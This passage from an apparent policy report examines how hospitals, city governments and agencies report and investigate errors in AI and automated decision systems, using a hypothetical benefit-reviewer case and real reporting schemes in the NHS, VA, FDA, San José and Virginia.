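NHS England's *A just culture guide for information governance and cyber security* illustrates the problem with the case of Dr H, a doctor who started a new job and was too busy to complete her induction. Months later she entered her password on a form linked from a fraudulent email. She then saw a warning about the email but did not report what she had done, because the computers still worked. Later, staff could not get into their accounts.

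Dr H's employer had already had three similar incidents that year. It worried that a fourth report to national bodies might lead to regulatory action, so it went to its regional health board first. Its investigation concluded that Dr H should have reported the incident, but that her employer should have done more to prevent it and to help her report it. The employer changed its policy to give staff time for security training before starting work. If it had only disciplined Dr H, the next busy doctor would probably have missed the training too.

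### An official who reports fifty wrong approvals

Suppose the housing-benefit software reads yearly bonuses as monthly pay and recommends cutting the benefit of everyone affected. Over five months, one reviewer approves fifty of these recommendations, which cost the households an average of £300 each, or £15,000 in total. Then she notices the word "annual" on a payslip and realizes the error. Her name is on all fifty decisions. If she says nothing, she and her colleagues will probably go on making the same mistake.

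If she reported the problem anonymously, the city would learn about the bonuses and could search its records for other cases, but nobody could ask her what the screen had shown or why the payslip had finally made her suspicious. Anonymity would not protect her for long either, because the city would start by opening the fifty files. A confidential report to a named person would allow follow-up questions, and NHS England recommends that organizations offer this. The reviewer would have to trust that person, so the city might need an outside body to receive reports, as American aviation did, and would have to pay for it.

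The city could also separate learning from discipline. One team would find out why the software and the review had failed, and it would not pass the reviewer's account to her managers. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body also investigates without attributing blame or liability. This separation would be a problem if the reviewer had noticed the fault in the second month and kept approving cases to meet her target, because the investigators would know about misconduct that just culture does not protect but could not tell her managers. The city needs a narrow exception for such cases and should tell staff about it in advance, though any exception will make some of them hesitate.

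The city should promise not to discipline her for the honest errors she disclosed, wherever else the evidence appears. Otherwise, a manager could punish her using the fifty files, even if the report itself is protected. In Finland, the city still could not stop a prosecutor from charging her with a negligent breach of duty, and leaving fifty households short of rent money might not count as minor.

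Whistleblower law would not fully solve the reviewer's problem. Two campaign groups, the Future of Life Institute and The Future Society, recommended linking the EU's whistleblower directive to its draft AI Act. Hirvonen thought this worthwhile, but pointed out that it would not remove the tension between personal liability and sharing information about one's own mistakes. Whistleblower protection would help the reviewer more if her managers ignored her report and she had to take it elsewhere.

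Public-records law can create a similar conflict. The reviewer may stay silent if a journalist could obtain her full statement, but if the city keeps the whole investigation secret, nobody outside can check how long the fault lasted. The city could publish what went wrong, the dates and the number of households affected, and withhold her name and her account. In a small office, colleagues might still guess who she was. Finland's automation rules require authorities to publish the decision to start using a system and to keep a record of errors, but the rules do not themselves require authorities to publish that record.

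A confidentiality clause in the supplier's contract could prevent the city from warning other cities that might use the same software and have the same problem with bonuses. The city therefore needs to secure the right to share information about faults before it signs, while it still has some bargaining power. Legal reporting duties may not be enough to warn other cities. Hirvonen found that the draft AI Act mainly directed incident reports to providers and supervisory authorities, and she doubted that other organizations would learn much from them.

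The city must also tell each of the fifty households that the decision was wrong, why it was wrong and how to get its money back, even though this makes the error public. It can do so without naming the reviewer. The Public Law Project wants British law to require public bodies to tell people when an automated tool has contributed to a decision about them, since people cannot challenge a tool's use if they do not know about it.

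Finland already requires this for fully automated decisions. If the software had cut the fifty benefits without a reviewer, the authority would have had to say so in each notice. Each household could also have asked the authority to reconsider free of charge, and a person would have had to decide that request. The 2023 rules don't require such a notice when a person reviewed the case, even if the reviewer followed the software every time.

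Compensation is easier to combine with no-blame reporting if the city pays it without requiring proof that the reviewer was negligent. The households would get their £300 back, plus any late fees on their rent, and the reviewer could describe her mistake without becoming liable for £15,000. If the households had to prove that she was at fault to be paid, the city's lawyers would have a reason to discourage her from reporting.

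Some households may still feel that the city has used public money to escape the consequences of its mistakes. Hirvonen cites Maranke Wieringa's warning that accountability without consequences can turn into "virtue-washing". But the consequences need not fall on the reviewer. Hirvonen suggests that withdrawing a dangerous system might improve safety more than a fine would. The city could stop using the software's income estimates until someone outside the team had checked that they handled bonuses correctly. It could also require the manager who set the twelve-minute limit to explain it in public.

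## What hospital reporting systems record about AI

Protecting staff who report errors helps only if they know when software played a part. Hospitals are a good place to check whether staff know this, because hospitals already collect safety reports and now use a lot of artificial intelligence (AI), from models that analyze X-rays to chat tools that draft notes. So far, their reporting systems contain very little about AI.

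### Pennsylvania's search

Pennsylvania's patient safety database receives more than 300,000 reports a year. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events*, Taylor (2025) searched a limited sample of them for events that AI had caused, prevented or detected. Taylor is a research scientist at the Patient Safety Authority, the state agency that runs the database and published the study in its October newsletter (Patient Safety Authority, 2025). In the events he found, the software was mainly used to detect patients about to leave their beds, interpret data from monitoring devices, read images and transcribe dictated notes.

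In most of the reports, AI had helped. Often the software caught an important finding on a scan that a person had overlooked. Other reports described software that predicted when a patient was about to get out of bed. Frequently its warning was correct, but the patient fell because staff could not get there in time.

Very few reports described AI as a cause. In some, the AI had misread an image. In others, a new program for a monitoring device produced so many notifications that staff reportedly took longer to find an urgent one.

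This pattern probably reflects what people notice as much as how well the software works. When software catches a fracture that a radiologist missed, the catch is the reason for the report, so the report mentions the software. When both miss the fracture, nobody has anything to report until the patient comes back in pain, and that report will probably describe a missed fracture without mentioning software.

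Taylor also thinks the true number of AI-related events could be higher. Analysts may overlook AI if the reporter does not write "AI", "artificial intelligence" or the name of the product. The reporter may not know that a device uses AI, or may not realize that its design contributed to the error. A clinician may also follow a poor recommendation that nobody recognizes as poor until much later. Taylor asks staff to write "AI" in their reports, name the software and describe the full context. That will make reports easier to find, but only when staff know that AI was involved.

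The same newsletter describes a nurse who noticed a silent failure in a much simpler device. At around 10 p.m., she reported that her pager was not receiving alarms for a patient with an irregular heartbeat, although it had worked at 7 p.m. She sent test messages to her colleagues' pagers, and none of them worked either. The fault affected the whole hospital, but no other unit had noticed. She stationed a nurse at the central monitor, and engineers had the alarms working again by 12.30 a.m. She noticed the fault because she was expecting alarms for that patient, whereas a nurse who relies on a sepsis alert doesn't expect one, since most patients never trigger a warning.

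### Chat tools in veterans' hospitals

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) lets its hospital staff use two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patient information. A doctor pastes in clinical information with an instruction, called a prompt, and can copy the result, such as a draft note, into the patient's record. The next doctor may base a decision on the note, even though it is not a recommendation.

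According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), VA cannot measure how widely staff use generative AI chat tools for clinical work. The inspectors instead looked at an app where staff share prompts. Of its 135 prompts, 79 were clinical: 56 for writing clinical notes, 17 for summaries and 6 for other purposes.

The inspectors then searched VA's patient-safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, for any mention of AI. They found none.

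VA's tools had very likely made some mistakes. The inspectors cite a study of AI-written clinical documentation that found invented content at a rate of 1.5 per cent. The study classed 44 per cent of that content as major, meaning that it could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The rate for VA's tools may be higher or lower.

The reporting system had no category for AI. VA's patient-safety office told the inspectors that a safety manager might classify an event by what happened to the patient and leave out the role of a chat tool. If an AI summary omitted an allergy and the patient then received the wrong drug, the manager might record only a medication error.

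VA also has no process for labelling notes that staff wrote with AI. Investigators therefore cannot find those notes when a problem comes to light, and doctors reading a patient's notes have no label showing whether a colleague used AI or checked its output. The inspectors did disclose their own use of AI. An appendix explains that they used Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and other evidence, and that they checked the output against the sources.

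VA is testing a similar product, Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts notes. It classes this tool as "high-impact", so it has to test the tool before deployment, monitor its performance and train the people who use it. VA did not put the chat tools in the same class, even though most of the shared clinical prompts did a similar job. Its AI leaders compared the chat tools to a search engine. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a chat tool writes new text instead of finding links to websites.

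VA leaders had a reason for their approach. In a 2025 memorandum, the White House budget office told agencies to remove unnecessary bureaucracy around AI, and one VA leader described pushing risk management "down to the lowest reasonable level". But the memorandum also requires safeguards proportionate to the expected risk, and even a careful doctor cannot see that colleagues in forty other hospitals are correcting the same mistake.

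In January, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had already warned VA that its health service had no formal mechanism for identifying, tracking or resolving the risks of AI that generates text. In 2025, VA's patient-safety office had asked the Defense Health Agency, which shares the reporting system, to add AI to the list of possible causes, but nobody had made a formal decision. The review, a short memorandum, seems to have had some effect. VA then gave the safety office a seat on a committee that assesses AI. The office also planned to add an AI category to the next version of the reporting system and to teach staff to recognize AI-related events.

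In June, the inspectors made three recommendations. VA should define which clinical uses of the chat tools it permits and who oversees them. It should consider extending the safeguards for Ambient AI Scribe to the chat tools. It should include AI in its existing safety programmes and train staff to report AI-related events. VA agreed to the first in principle and to the other two outright, with a target date of April 2027 for all three.

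VA's new guidance will include penalties for inappropriate use of the tools, which could discourage reporting. A doctor who uses a chat tool for a purpose that VA does not permit, and later finds an error in the note, will have a good reason to leave the tool out of her report. VA could avoid this by promising not to penalize honest misuse that staff disclose themselves.

### A box to tick

MedStar Health, an American hospital group, lets staff indicate in a safety report that AI may have been involved. Raj Ratwani, who directs its human factors centre, calls this "a weak solution" in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026). He doesn't expect it to catch much, because staff may blame something else for the problem. Staff also can't report errors they miss. In simulations Ratwani describes, doctors answered patients' messages using AI-written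 drafts, and when a draft contained an error, 75 per cent of the doctors missed it.

Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, is adding a similar flag to its own system. Clinicians who understand AI also help review some of the reports, and they may recognize a connection that the reporter missed. Staff can send problems that do not concern safety to a separate inbox. Duke's approach looks more promising than a flag alone, although reviewers can still only examine events that somebody reports.

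### What ECRI's survey can show

ECRI, an American patient-safety non-profit, surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Thirty-one per cent had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34 per cent had not, and 35 per cent were unsure. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, reported an AI error that had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

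The figures of 31 and 9 per cent are shares of respondents, so they do not measure how often AI is wrong or what proportion of patients it affects. Someone who saw one bad output all year counts the same as someone who saw one every morning, and the survey did not count correct outputs. The answers also depend on what respondents believed, and some of the outputs they distrusted may have been right.

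The figure of 31 per cent could be too low, because managers hear about many errors only if staff tell them. It could also be too high, because people who have had trouble with AI may be keener to answer questions about it. Even if ECRI had chosen its 124 respondents at random, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way.

The most useful result may be that 35 per cent were unsure whether they had come across an error, even though knowing about errors is part of their job.

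ECRI published the survey along with an appeal for more reports, so it has an interest in showing that information is lacking. Its Problem Reporting Network has collected reports about medical devices since 1972 and now has a pathway for reports about AI. A nurse or a hospital can report a suspected error for free and in confidence, whether or not it reached a patient. ECRI's clinical and engineering experts investigate and tell the reporter what they found. If they identify a risk, ECRI sends a hazard report to manufacturers, health-care providers and regulators.

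ECRI investigates every report it receives, unlike NASA, which does not verify pilots' reports. These investigations should help with AI, since a nurse who suspects a faulty score usually cannot test the software herself.

### Reports about medical devices

Companies that sell medical devices in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates the devices, about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Because these reports are compulsory, the FDA's database might be expected to give a fuller picture of AI than the hospital systems do.

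*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis of 266 reports about devices that use machine learning, of which 16 per cent described actual harm and 4 per cent described near misses. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) classified 108 of 429 reports (25 per cent) as potentially related to AI. Another 148 contained too little information to tell.

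Later studies have covered more devices and found similar problems. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98 per cent of the reports. Two products, a blood glucose monitor and a machine that identifies microbes, had 594 between them.

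The two products with the most reports are not necessarily the worst. Babic and colleagues point out that their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting, and nobody knows how often people used each device. Many of the glucose monitor's reports described user mistakes, such as testing with an expired cartridge. By contrast, a heart-rate monitoring system had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

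None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 32 per cent gave no date, compared with about 22 per cent for medical devices in general. These gaps are a particular problem for AI, because a model can work well in one hospital and badly in another. The database recorded two deaths, but according to the descriptions, neither family had blamed the device.

Some failures would not appear even in complete reports. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that estimates that a patient has an 80 per cent chance of having a disease. If she turns out to be healthy, the device may still be accurate, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, the device is badly inaccurate, and no report about any one of those patients would reveal it.

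A lack of reports is weak evidence that a device is safe. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 reports, which concerned only 36 devices, about 5 per cent of those examined. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) checked 903 devices against the FDA's database and manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries. It found nothing in either source for 826 devices, yet 22 of these had a recall, just over half of the study's 43 recalls. The study matched devices by name, so it may have missed some reports.

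Ren and colleagues suggest that vague reports may be a warning sign because they may conceal serious malfunctions. Of the 18 devices with at least one report or notice categorised as "insufficient information", nine had a recall, compared with 34 of the other 885. After adjusting for other differences between devices, the researchers estimated that the risk of recall was about three times as high for the 18 devices. The link is uncertain, because the plausible range ran from slightly below the other devices' risk to almost 13 times as high.

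Sebin and Karaman Sebin conclude that such reports show AI can contribute to harm, but not how often it does. The reports rarely distinguish the AI's role in an incident from that of the hardware, the data transfer or the user. A legal duty to report does not solve that problem if the person filling in the form cannot tell what went wrong.

### Voluntary reports without names

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which works with hospitals, technology companies and patient groups, favour voluntary reporting. Their joint guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, was announced on 17 September 2025 (CHAI, 2025). It advises hospitals to record AI-related events in their own incident systems, as they would any other safety event. AI-related events include near misses, unsafe recommendations, biased outputs and a sharp loss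 of accuracy after a software update.

The hospital should then share the event with an independent organization, which can pass on the lesson without identifying the hospital or the patient. The guidance calls this "blinded" reporting. The hospital could use one of the Patient Safety Organizations that already collect legally privileged reports, or CHAI's planned registry of health AI. If the software is a regulated medical device, the hospital should also report the event through the FDA's channels.

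The Joint Commission and CHAI argue that a voluntary system lets hospitals learn from each other without new regulation that could hold back useful tools. Hospitals may also report more frankly if nobody will publish their names. However, a hospital that never looks for AI errors will have none to report, and the guidance cannot require it to look. The Joint Commission has since released a voluntary certification in responsible AI use, according to the trade magazine 24x7. This may give some hospitals an incentive to look for errors, though probably those that were already doing so.

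Earlier experience with voluntary reporting is not encouraging. In the federal study of harm to Medicare patients, hospitals reported few of the events they had no duty to report, although that count left out Patient Safety Organizations.

Removing names from incident reports can also remove information that other hospitals need. They do not need to know where an error happened, but without the product's name and version they cannot check whether they have the same problem.

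### What a useful report contains

Suppose the invented hospital installs a new version of its sepsis alert on 3 March. The old version ignored any blood result that had not come back, but the new one treats it as normal. Nobody at the hospital knows about this difference. Two nights later, a 71-year-old man on a surgical ward has a fever and a fast pulse, and the laboratory is slow with his blood count. His score stays at 22, below the alert threshold of 30. When the result arrives at 3.50 a.m., his score rises to 41, and a warning appears at 4 a.m.

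An ordinary incident report might read "delay in treating sepsis, patient moved to intensive care". A more useful one would record the AI system, its version, the input, the output, what people did and what happened to the patient.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| System | Sepsis alert, surgical ward |
| Version | 4.2, installed 3 March; warning threshold 30 |
| Input | At 2 a.m.: age 71, temperature 38.9 °C, pulse 118, blood count not yet back |
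| Output | Score of 22 and no warning from 2 a.m. to 3.45 a.m.; score of 41 and a warning at 4 a.m. |
| Human action | At 2.10 a.m. the nurse found him drowsy, took the absence of a warning as reassuring and planned to check again at 4 a.m.; she called a doctor at 4.05 a.m. |
| Outcome | Antibiotics at 4.30 a.m., about two hours later than if the alert had worked; three days in intensive care; full recovery |

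An analyst who has the input and the version can run the old software on the same data. If the old software gives a score of 34, the update is the likely cause. She can then search for every patient since 3 March who had a fever and was waiting for a blood count, including those whose nurses reported nothing. Without the version, she might spend days examining the laboratory. The version is worth recording because updates are common. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 study in which 45 per cent of FDA-approved AI devices for radiology had received a software update.

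Reports need separate entries for the software's output and the human action because staff do not always follow the software. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study of 16 Kenyan clinics that used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chat tools. Reviewers later examined 1,469 patient visits and found harmful recommendations from the model in 115. Sixty-seven of those recommendations ended up in the final record. A report that gave only the recommendation, or only the final record, would not show whether the clinician had caught the error.

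The nurse should not have to complete the whole form, because she probably does not know which version of the alert she is using and is unlikely to look it up at the end of a night shift. If she enters the patient and the time, the hospital's computers could fill in the first four fields from their logs. Before sharing the report, the hospital could remove the patient's age, the ward and the exact times, but keep the version number and the fact that the blood count was missing. Another hospital using version 4.2 could then check its own alert the same day.

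Only the nurse can explain why she waited until 4 a.m. If she expects a reprimand, she may write only that she called a doctor at 4.05. The hospital could still find the software fault, but it would not learn that she had taken the absence of a warning to mean that her patient was well.

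## How cities and public agencies handle AI incidents

Hospitals can report AI errors through safety-reporting systems they have run for years. A city may have no similar system, but it probably has a procedure for hacked or infected computers. The *AI Incident Response Plan* (2024) of San José, California, builds on that kind of procedure, following five phases from a guide to computer-security incidents by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American standards agency.

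The plan defines an AI incident broadly, as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. The harm can be as small as an expense the city could easily refund. If there is a plausible argument that harm occurred, the response team should lean towards finding that it did.

### Who responds in San José

Suppose the invented city adopts San José's plan. The city's software read yearly bonuses as monthly pay, and a reviewer approved fifty wrong benefit cuts as a result. Under the plan, the reviewer reports the error by emailing the city's privacy officer. Residents and outside organizations can also report by email.

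The privacy officer decides whether the case is serious enough for a formal response. The possible grounds are falling accuracy, suspected bias, broken human oversight, a system that stops working, suspected harm to someone's livelihood, and the discovery of confidential city data in the training of a public AI model. This case qualifies as harm to livelihood because fifty households have lost rent money. It may not qualify as falling accuracy, since the software may have misread bonuses from the first day.

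The privacy officer then grades the incident.

| Level | Typical incident | Who manages it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, low | A usually accurate system makes occasional errors that do not affect anyone's livelihood | AI response team and the system's owner |
| 2, medium | A system makes frequent errors or sometimes prevents staff from overriding it, usually in a less critical area such as recreation | AI response team and chief information officer |
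| 3, high | Bias, a privacy violation or a harmful recommendation affects an area such as civil rights, health care or employment | AI response team, senior managers, the department head, elected officials, human resources and public relations |

The fifty cuts probably belong at Level 3. The levels are defined without numbers, so an error that puts one person out of work could get the same grade as one that puts a thousand people out of work. Under the plan, the city should develop a risk matrix to help with grading.

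The response team's permanent members are the privacy officer and cybersecurity staff. They may know very little about how housing benefit works, so they would depend on the department for that knowledge.

### From preparation to review

During preparation, the team trains, rehearses an invented incident at least once a year and keeps a "jump bag" with a notebook, two laptops and a printed list of contacts. Managers must have an alternative ready for every critical system in case it fails. Staff should hear about past AI incidents so they can avoid repeating them.

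Detection and analysis begin when somebody reports a problem. If the privacy officer declares an incident, the team starts collecting data and brings in the city's lawyers, who guide the investigation and consider the city's liability.

In the third phase, containment, the team limits the damage and isolates the affected parts of the system. The team also logs who handled each piece of evidence, when, and where they stored it. People sign when they pass an item on.

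In the fourth phase, eradication and recovery, the team looks for the root cause, pauses the system, adds safeguards and tests it before staff use it again. Finally, the team reviews whether a missing or ignored policy contributed, whether the right people heard about the incident in time, and what has to change. It puts the answers into an action plan with deadlines.

### What the security model leaves out

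This sequence suits a virus on a payroll server, where the team can disconnect the server, remove the virus and restore the earlier state. But the housing-benefit software was already misreading bonuses in its earlier state. San José's plan tells staff to restore a system to the configuration in its AI FactSheet, a standard description that the supplier fills in, and to verify that it meets its original objective. If nobody thought about bonuses when they wrote the FactSheet, the software could pass this check and still misread them.

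Repairing the system properly would still leave the fifty households £15,000 short. The plan has no step for finding decisions the system has already affected, reversing them or telling the people concerned. A conscientious manager could still do all three, but the plan's section on external communications is mostly about coordination and caution, such as consulting lawyers before speaking publicly.

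The evidence log has a similar weakness. Its list of details to record includes a computer's serial number and network address, which help prove in court that nobody swapped or altered the machine, but doesn't specifically include the income the software received, the estimate it produced or what the reviewer did next. Investigators could add these because the list is open-ended, but a team under pressure might not.

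The *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with American intelligence agencies, warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks. It recommends writing a short-term containment plan for each system before deployment, setting out what will happen to the system until the cause is known. For the housing-benefit software, the plan might be to keep paying every household its current amount while reviewers check bonuses by hand.

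San José's definition of near harm would exclude many of the errors that reviewers catch, because an outside factor must have prevented the harm, and that factor can't be a safeguard created for that purpose. For example, if software counts a salary twice, the error qualifies as near harm if a colleague from another department happens to see the file and notices the mistake, but not if a reviewer whose job is to check the software catches it.

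The city took its definitions from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Excluding routine corrections makes some sense there, because they would swamp the more serious cases. A city has more to gain from knowing about them, because if its reviewers catch the same mistake thirty times a month, they will probably miss it sooner or later. Enough catches might be reported to the privacy officer as a fall in accuracy, but only if someone is counting them.

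### Virginia's playbook

The *AI Incident Response Playbook Template*, which the Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics wrote for state agencies to adapt, covers wrong decisions more directly. Its list of incidents includes inaccurate results that affect citizens and model output whose quality falls below a threshold the agency has set. An agency using the playbook would therefore treat the fifty benefit cuts as an incident even if the software ran exactly as its programmers intended.

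Under the playbook, the reviewer would immediately tell the system's owner. If the system is causing material harm, such as denying benefits, the owner should stop it within an hour if possible. Within four hours, a team would contain the error and work out how many people it affected. If the error began with an update, the team could restore the previous version.

The agency has 48 hours to notify people when inaccurate personal information from an AI system has affected decisions about them. A template letter explains what happened, what the agency is doing about it and how to correct a record or complain to the attorney general's office. The investigation must finish within five business days and consider whether human review failed as well as the model. Within ten business days, the agency must correct the information and reverse the affected decisions "if needed". A final review follows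 within twenty business days.

The first letter may include little about the cause because it goes out before the investigation ends. Five days is also very short if finding the cause can take weeks, and a hurried team might settle for the first plausible explanation. Still, households that learn of the error within 48 hours can warn their landlords and avoid some late fees.

Virginia also counts significantly inaccurate information as an incident when someone catches it before it affects a decision, whether in the course of their work or by luck. These incidents are Level 2, the middle of three levels. Level 1, the most serious, includes significantly inaccurate automated decisions about benefits, rights or safety.

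The grading can be hard to apply. In one of the playbook's examples, fraud-detection software flags 50 legitimate benefit applications as high-risk, which delays them. The agency stops automated actions based on the scores, has people review the applications, tells the applicants and looks for the cause. The playbook classifies this as Level 2, presumably because the applications were delayed rather than refused. But a delay could cause an applicant to miss a rent payment, so an agency could reasonably choose Level 1, which would require immediate notice to its lawyers and its data governance officer.

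The accompanying form, Burroughs's *AI Incident Response Plan Form*, has entries for the system's name, supplier and version, the number of people affected, how long the incident lasted and why existing controls did not prevent it. It has no separate entries for the software's output and the official's response to it, so an investigator would have to remember to include them elsewhere. It also has an entry for contributing factors, which should make investigators less likely to stop at the first person who made a mistake.

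### How the templates spread

San José's plan shares its wording with a template for other governments from the GovAI Coalition, a partnership of American public agencies that the city helped to start in November 2023. The city hosts the template on its website. By March 2024, the Coalition had more than 400 members from over 150 agencies, according to its *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024). The Coalition wanted 100 agencies to adopt policies or practices based on its templates within a year.

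A small town with no AI specialist can copy a workable plan in an afternoon, but it will also copy the plan's gaps unless somebody fills them. The GovAI Coalition's *AI Governance Starter Guide* assigns the incident plan to an agency's cybersecurity expert, who may not think to add a step for repaying benefits. The earlier guide also involves privacy and AI staff, which is better, but a benefits manager should take part too.

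The Coalition also offers a standard agreement that agencies can attach to contracts with AI suppliers. Its ten provisions cover subjects such as performance, bias, human oversight, incident response and auditing. The District of Columbia's *AI Procurement Handbook* has a contract addendum with very similar headings, and its wording shows how extensive a supplier's duty to report might be.

The District's addendum requires a supplier to investigate a suspected AI incident if the contracting officer asks, and to report the findings promptly. The addendum defines an incident as a document that alleges harm or near harm, such as a complaint, a legal claim or an incident report, so this duty does little to address errors that nobody has noticed.

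A separate clause requires the supplier to monitor the system and promptly tell the District if the system's behaviour breaks certain requirements. The supplier must therefore report some errors even if nobody complains. But the performance requirement obliges the supplier to report accuracy and sets no minimum, so a supplier that discovered the misread bonuses might argue that it had broken no requirement and had nothing to report. A city could close this gap by requiring suppliers to report wrong outputs that affect decisions.

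The addendum also makes the supplier cover third-party claims arising from the supplier's acts or omissions, even if the District was partly negligent. This gives the supplier a strong reason to prevent errors but a weaker reason to disclose those its software causes. Any reports it makes go to the District, and other cities using the same software may not hear about them.

A city that leaves such a clause out of a contract may have to wait years to add it. The Federation of American Scientists, which wants states to adopt standard AI clauses, notes that some contracts last a decade or more.

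### What staff risk and what the public sees

The City of San José's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2024) requires staff to report harm from AI to their supervisor, the privacy officer and the Office of Employee Relations within 24 hours of discovering it. Violations of the policy can lead to discipline, up to dismissal.

An employee who conceals harm therefore risks discipline, but so does one who reports harm she helped cause by breaking the policy. The policy makes no exception for honest mistakes that staff disclose. The city may have good reasons to involve its employee relations office, but a reviewer could easily see this as the start of a disciplinary case. European aviation law also requires people to report, but it limits how employers can use the reports.

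Virginia's playbook and form do not protect people who report incidents either, and the form asks for the names of those who discovered and reported the incident. But the playbook's examples are fairly lenient. For instance, it suggests corrective training for an employee who pastes a citizen's complaint into a public chatbot. An agency could easily turn this leniency into a written promise.

The documents from San José and Virginia do not require anyone to publish incident counts or share near misses with other governments. Virginia agencies must notify the state's data office if citizens' personal information reaches an unauthorized AI system. If inaccurate information from an AI system leads to wrong decisions, the notification list includes only the people affected. The state office may give advice on serious incidents, but nothing ensures that it learns when several agencies have had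 the same problem.

Public registers of algorithms could fill part of this gap. According to the City of San José's *AI Handbook* (2024), the city adds approved AI systems to an online inventory, along with the supplier's FactSheet and the department's assessment of the system's likely impact. Departments report annually on how they use data and how effective each project is, and residents can comment. Residents can learn from the inventory that a system exists and what it is for, but the handbook's description of the inventory does not include a list of incidents, so they may not learn when a system has failed.

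Some systems may never reach the inventory. The handbook makes a full review optional for software that follows fixed rules, such as a tax calculator. It requires a review when software takes over a decision that people traditionally made. That should cover the most worrying cases, but a rule that only recommends whom to investigate might not get a review.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has published the fairness assessment of its advances model, but other agencies cannot learn from it what went wrong in individual cases.

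### Proposals for shared reporting

The American government has considered making suppliers report AI failures to the agencies that buy their products. Under a 2024 federal memorandum, suppliers of systems that affect people's rights or safety were to disclose serious incidents and malfunctions within 72 hours, or in a time suited to their severity, according to the legal summary *OMB Requirements for AI Acquisition Will Impact Government Contractors*. A serious malfunction could be a benefit system wrongly rejecting claims.

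In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, proposed a contract clause with the same 72-hour deadline. The clause took its definition of an incident from federal information-security law, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). Under that definition, a wrong benefit score from software that nobody had attacked would probably not count as an incident. Reports would go to the contracting officer and the federal cybersecurity agency, according to Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm.

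GSA asked for comments on a revised version on 17 June 2026. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), an industry group, replied that the clause still departed from common commercial practice. Suppliers understandably want to avoid special rules for one customer. But if the final clause keeps the security definition, they could meet the 72-hour deadline every time without ever reporting a wrong decision.

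A proposal for the Department of Defense comes closer to the way aviation treats hazards, because people could report a problem before anyone is injured. According to *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, military staff and contractors could report an AI system that causes unintended harm or foreseeably could, operates outside its approved limits, or becomes materially less reliable. NIST is also considering new guidance on AI incidents, which could eventually reach civilian agencies and cities.

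In Britain, an opinion article on Apolitical, a website for public servants, calls for public bodies to describe AI near misses in a common language and share the lessons without names. It gives the example of a July 2026 case in which the High Court recorded that submissions for the Crown Prosecution Service had cited two legal authorities that did not exist. The service said that generative AI might have invented them, but blamed inadequate checking. Somebody noticed the mistake before the main extradition hearing, and it did not affect the outcome.

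The service apologized, reviewed 78 other cases the same lawyer had handled and shared the lessons internally. The article describes this response as proportionate but notes that checking one lawyer's cases shows only whether she repeated the error. Her colleagues and lawyers at other public bodies may use the same tools and check their work in the same way, and an internal review does not warn those at other bodies.

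## Finding errors that no one reports

The Crown Prosecution Service reviewed 78 cases because somebody had spotted a mistake in another case. If nobody spots the first mistake, an organization has to look for errors itself. It can re-check a sample of decisions, watch for changes in the software's behaviour, compare error rates between groups of people, or study overrides and appeals.

### Why one caseworker cannot see errors double

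Suppose 1 per cent of the invented city's software recommendations are wrong, and an update raises this to 2 per cent. Even if a caseworker who handles 20 cases a week recognized every wrong recommendation, she would find one about every five weeks before the update and every two and a half weeks after it. She is unlikely to notice the difference, because even at the higher rate she has about a one in five chance of going four weeks without seeing an error.

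The number of cases needed to detect the change depends on how much risk of a wrong conclusion the city will accept. A common choice is 80 per cent power at the two-sided 5 per cent level. This means that if the error rate really has doubled, the test will detect it four times out of five, and if nothing has changed, the test will give a false alarm one time in twenty. The number of cases, n, is then approximately:

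n = (1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the old error rate, 0.01, and p₁ is the new one, 0.02. The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The result is about 980 cases, which would take one caseworker 49 weeks and an office of 50 caseworkers one week.

Smaller changes take many more cases to detect, about 3,500 for a rise from 1 to 1.5 per cent. The formula also assumes that the city already knows its old error rate. If it has to measure both rates, it needs about 2,300 cases from before the update and as many from after it to detect a rise from 1 to 2 per cent.

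To measure its error rate, the office also needs a second official to look at the payslips in every case and work out what each household should have received. At half an hour a case, checking 980 of the 1,000 cases would take one person about three months.

### Re-checking decisions at random

The checks should include cases that the software did not flag, because otherwise the city cannot estimate how many errors the software misses. The city's reviewers look at 800 of its 40,000 housing-benefit claims each month. Suppose an official checks 200 of the other 39,200, chosen at random, and finds overpayments in six. That suggests the software missed about 1,200 overpayments, though the true number could plausibly be from 400 to 2,500.

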